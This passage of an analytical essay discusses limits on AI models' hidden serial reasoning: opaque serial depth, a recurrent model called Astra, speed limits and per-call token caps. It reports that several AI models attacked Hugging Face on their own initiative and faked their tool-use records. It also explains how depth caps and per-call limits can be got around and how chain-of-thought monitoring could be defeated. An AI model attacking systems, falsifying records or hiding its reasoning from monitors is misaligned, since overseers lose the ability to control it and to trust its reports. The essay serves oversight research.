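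### What counts as readable text

Any such measure depends on which nodes count as readable, and DeepMind's definition leaves that to the user. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research propose a specific test. A model's output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
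- The developer hasn't added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw internal states.
- The developer hasn't changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training doesn't adjust the model by sending error signals back through the tokens, as it does between layers.

A scheme can fail the test even if every intermediate step is in English. For example, a developer could train one network to translate a model's internal state into a long passage of text and another to translate it back, then place this pair between successive forward passes. The English might be only a code for the internal state.

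By contrast, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training has made it garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that a company could calculate a model's depth before training it. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning, and they recommend measuring that separately.

Sheffield and colleagues use gates that can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, which lets them merge several of DeepMind's steps into one. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, compared with DeepMind's 4,490. A legal limit of 5,000 operations would therefore mean little unless it specified how to count them. For models whose design is secret, they suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

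Among open models, the researchers find that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this trend implies that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are deeper than the others for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 is deeper because its design is partly recurrent, which the researchers find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 operations but can't support any real reasoning, so they regard its high score as a flaw in their measure.

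### Width inside a forward pass

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, a hidden width of *d* and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Making each layer 1,024 times as wide raises it by only 45%, even though each layer then has about a million times as many weights.

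It isn't clear how well models use this width to reason about several things at once. Two researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to answer without writing any steps. Given a starting number and a sequence of alternating additions and multiplications, it learned to carry out up to five operations. When they gave it two sequences and asked for the sum of the results, it managed about four operations in total, three in one sequence and one in the other. If it could run both calculations in parallel, it should have managed nearly five in each.

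The same model learned to add at least 50 numbers at once, so it could use its width on a naturally parallel problem. The training was also fairly light, and more thorough training might have brought out more ability. Even if models can't follow several lines of thought in one forward pass, a developer with unlimited compute can run a separate copy for each.

Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure that does depend on width, the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. Suppose a developer has thousands of deeply recurrent agents that send each other messages in English, and switches them to exchanging internal states. The depth may barely change, but the second measure rises because the agents now form a single opaque system.

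### Astra, and how low a limit would have to be

Astra made these definitions a practical issue. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, as saying that the reports about the model's design, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn quotes several researchers who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to share evidence of how a model's design affects how well people can monitor it.

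OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which answers part of the concern about its recurrent architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. It also quotes Greenblatt's objection that the number of loops may be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could turn up later. It is unclear whether more loops would make the model much better. The largest published looped model uses only two, though a smaller one averaged 32.

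Baert (2026) raises a different objection in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*. A transformer uses stored results from earlier tokens to write each new one. Some looped designs save memory by letting later loops overwrite the results of earlier ones. The first loop on a new token can then use what the sixth loop on the previous token produced, so the hidden chain of computation gets longer with every token, even if the number of loops per token is fixed and the written tokens are meaningless filler. OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra stores its results this way, or whether its depth figure covers one token or a whole answer.

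Baert also tested how long a calculation models could do without writing any steps. Astra could handle calculations about seven times as long as GPT-4 could before its success rate fell to 50%. It used statistical shortcuts on some of them, but on versions designed to prevent this, it still did about three times as well as any other model tested. Astra may have hidden recurrence, or it may make better use of similar depth. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, supports the second explanation in general terms, reporting that better pretraining makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". In either case, a fixed cap on depth doesn't determine how much a model can do within it.

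Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes a test by Fabien Roger under which a model relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. Roger counts about 400 serial operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still meet the test. Geoffrey Irving has asked circuit complexity experts about such limits and reports their view that a bound on depth has to be very low to achieve much.

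Irving's position has some theoretical support. With enough width, the path-doubling transformer in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* needs only two and a half times as many layers to handle graphs millions of times as large. A cap on depth that leaves width unrestricted may therefore have to be much tighter than the figures suggest.

How tight a cap on serial reasoning needs to be also depends on what people want to prevent. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, and some faked the records of their tool use. A model that can fake these records may gain unmonitored time to think, so it wouldn't need to work out its whole plan within one forward pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to devise a reliable way of faking such records, but that ten or twenty times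 might be enough.

### A speed limit of 4 tokens a second

Agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote an average of 13 million tokens each in 88 hours. Under a speed limit of 4 tokens a second, the same text would take each agent about 38 days.

More agents might make up for the lost time. Suppose a certain share of each agent's work can go to additional agents without causing any delay, while the rest has to stay in order. Amdahl's law then gives these running times:

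| Share that can be spread | With ten times as many agents | With unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 days | 38 days |
| 50% | 21 days | 19 days |
| 80% | 11 days | 7.5 days |
| 90% | 7 days | 3.8 days |
| 99% | 4 days | 9 hours |

To get back to 88 hours with unlimited agents, the developer must be able to split just over 90% of the work among them. Nobody knows what share can actually be split. Many of the 13 million tokens probably went to failed or duplicated approaches, so the chain of reasoning the proof needed may have been much shorter.

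The parallelization penalty gives another estimate. The speed limit makes each agent about ten times slower. With an exponent of 0.8, the developer would need about 18 times as many agents to compensate, and they would write 1.8 times as many tokens in total. With an exponent of 0.4, it would need about 340 times as many agents, or 3.4 million, and 33 times as many tokens. That run would cost over $200 million at public prices. Trammell's robot factory shows that we can't trust any fixed exponent for teams that large.

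A developer that ignored the speed limit could buy more agents too. With the same number of chips and the same methods, it would stay about ten times faster than one that complied, however much of the work could be split among agents. So a company that obeys the limit can fall far behind one that doesn't, even if it adds enough agents to regain its old pace.

The limit would help a human supervisor read one agent's reasoning as it appears, since four tokens a second is roughly 180 words a minute. But the full run produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 600 years to read without a break. The speed limit doesn't reduce that total, and adding agents to compensate for the slower speed would probably increase it.

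### Speed against numbers

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Bostrom expected the fast mind to excel at tasks with many steps that must happen in order, and the collective at problems that divide into parts. A speed limit would rule out only the first kind. Bostrom also thought that either kind could eventually build the other, so the limit might only delay a fast mind unless it also applied to whatever the collective built.

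Some people argue that enough copies of a model would make any limit on its speed pointless. They point out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, yet brains outperformed much faster computers for decades, and conclude that intelligence must be mostly parallel. They also note that a wide enough neural network can, in theory, approximate any function.

The point about neurons holds for quick judgements, such as recognising a face in half a second, which takes about a hundred neural steps. But a brain may need years to find a proof, and a million others working in parallel can't always shorten that to minutes. The theoretical result doesn't help much either, because the required width may be exponential, as it is for a lookup table.

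Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that research on aligning AI needs a lot of serial time for people to develop ideas that build on earlier ones. He thought research on making AI more capable was easier to do in parallel. If he is right, a speed limit on AI researchers could slow alignment research more than capabilities research, because companies could restore the pace of capabilities research by adding copies, and this would work less well for alignment. Human alignment researchers would gain time only if the limit also slowed capabilities research. A limit on the number of copies would fit Soares's argument better, since it would mainly slow work that can be divided among copies.

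Lukas Finnveden, another author of the Redwood paper, argued in 2023 that large numbers of mediocre AI systems may be safer than a few brilliant ones. A company that can afford to train a capable model can also afford to run an enormous number of copies. When AI starts to contribute more to AI research than people do, each token would therefore contribute less than a human researcher does in a second of thought. The system would be productive because it took very many small steps, few of them too large for a human supervisor to follow.

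Finnveden also expected that developers couldn't afford to train a whole collective much, since even one run would be expensive. The agents would then have less chance to develop a private code. But reasoning models get a lot of training on the results of long chains, and Finnveden later accepted that this mostly undermines the hope that each step would stay easy to interpret. Mediocre thinking is also somewhat harder to supervise in serial than in parallel. A supervisor can judge each of a thousand separate attempts on its own, but may need to understand the earlier steps of a long chain to judge step 5,000. This is a reason to prefer width to depth even if width doesn't make a system any weaker.

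### Depth stored during training

A developer can also do the serial work before the cap applies. Chess networks trained on the results of searches play well without searching, and a language model might similarly learn from long chains of thought and then give good answers with short ones. Some researchers train models to do the work of several written steps in one forward pass. Under Redwood's definition this doesn't raise opaque serial depth, because the number of layers stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues also leave training out of the system they measure. They warn that a model with low depth might inherit dangerous skills by learning from a deeper one, and ask companies to disclose when they train models this way.

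Stored results of earlier serial reasoning help only as far as the new problem resembles the old ones. A model that has learned thousands of proofs may recognise which technique will work on the next one and save months of reasoning. However, solving a thousand time-lock puzzles doesn't help it solve a new one with different secret primes. Most research probably lies between these cases, with familiar steps that a model can compress and a few new ones that it has to work out.

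Regulators could respond by counting training towards the limit. Suppose a pretraining run makes 100,000 updates, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. If each update is about as deep as two forward passes, the whole run is about as deep as a chain of thought with 200,000 tokens. By this count, each Navier–Stokes agent reasoned 65 times as deeply as the pretraining run, although the training did far more work in parallel. Reinforcement learning can be much deeper than pretraining. A thousand updates that each have to wait for attempts of 30,000 tokens form a chain of 30 million tokens.

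A limit could therefore cover training without making it impossible, but it would not count the serial reasoning that went into the training data. When a model recalls a theorem from a textbook, it benefits from reasoning that may have taken mathematicians centuries. It also benefits from the reasoning behind data written by earlier AI models, and no regulator could work out how long a chain of reasoning went into every document.

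### Short calls joined into long chains

A cap on the length of each call is the easiest kind to get around. MAKER made over a million moves with calls of at most 750 tokens each. If a law limited every call to 1,000 tokens and an agent used 200 of them for notes to the next call, the agent could still write 13 million tokens of reasoning over 16,250 calls. The notes would make the total text 25% longer than the reasoning alone.

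Defenders of the cap can reply that some reasoning won't fit into 200 tokens of notes. A limit on what passes between calls could make the cap much more effective, particularly for crosswords and other tasks where a system has to track many details. But agents can save files and read them later, so the limit would have to cover every form of memory, as well as messages between agents. That would make it close to a cap on the whole system.

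Short calls may still be worth requiring for supervision, because they force the system to write down what it passes between calls. A monitor can check those notes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues want much the same benefit from readable tokens.

### Which cap binds on which problem

| Kind of problem | Caps that restrain it | Caps that hardly do |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempts sometimes succeed and a program can check them | None of the four | All four |
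| One chain needs many steps, but workers who share results need few rounds | Tokens per chain, if the attempts are independent | Tokens per chain, if calls can exchange results |
| A long procedure needs only short notes between steps | Speed, whole-system chain | Tokens per chain |
| Every step needs the last, and the model has to do each one itself | Speed, whole-system chain | Tokens per chain, if calls can pass on the result |
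| The model has to plan something without leaving a readable trace | Opaque serial depth | Tokens per chain, whole-system chain |

A speed limit only delays answers to the third and fourth kinds of problem. The whole-system cap can prevent an answer altogether, but only if it also covers the people and programs that carry results from one run to the next.

Limiting total compute would restrain the first kind of problem, because it restricts how many attempts a developer can make. By itself, it only weakly limits depth, since a single agent could reason for a century with the tokens used in the Navier–Stokes run.

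A compute limit would be more effective when combined with a speed limit. If the exponent were 0.4, a developer limited to the token budget of the original Navier–Stokes run couldn't make up for slow agents, because doing so would take 33 times that budget. If the work divided perfectly, ten times as many agents could each write a tenth as much and finish in about the same time within the budget. The compute limit would therefore stop developers from making up lost time only when parallel work is inefficient. Both limits would also become less restrictive as models improved, since a better model may need fewer tokens to solve the same problem.
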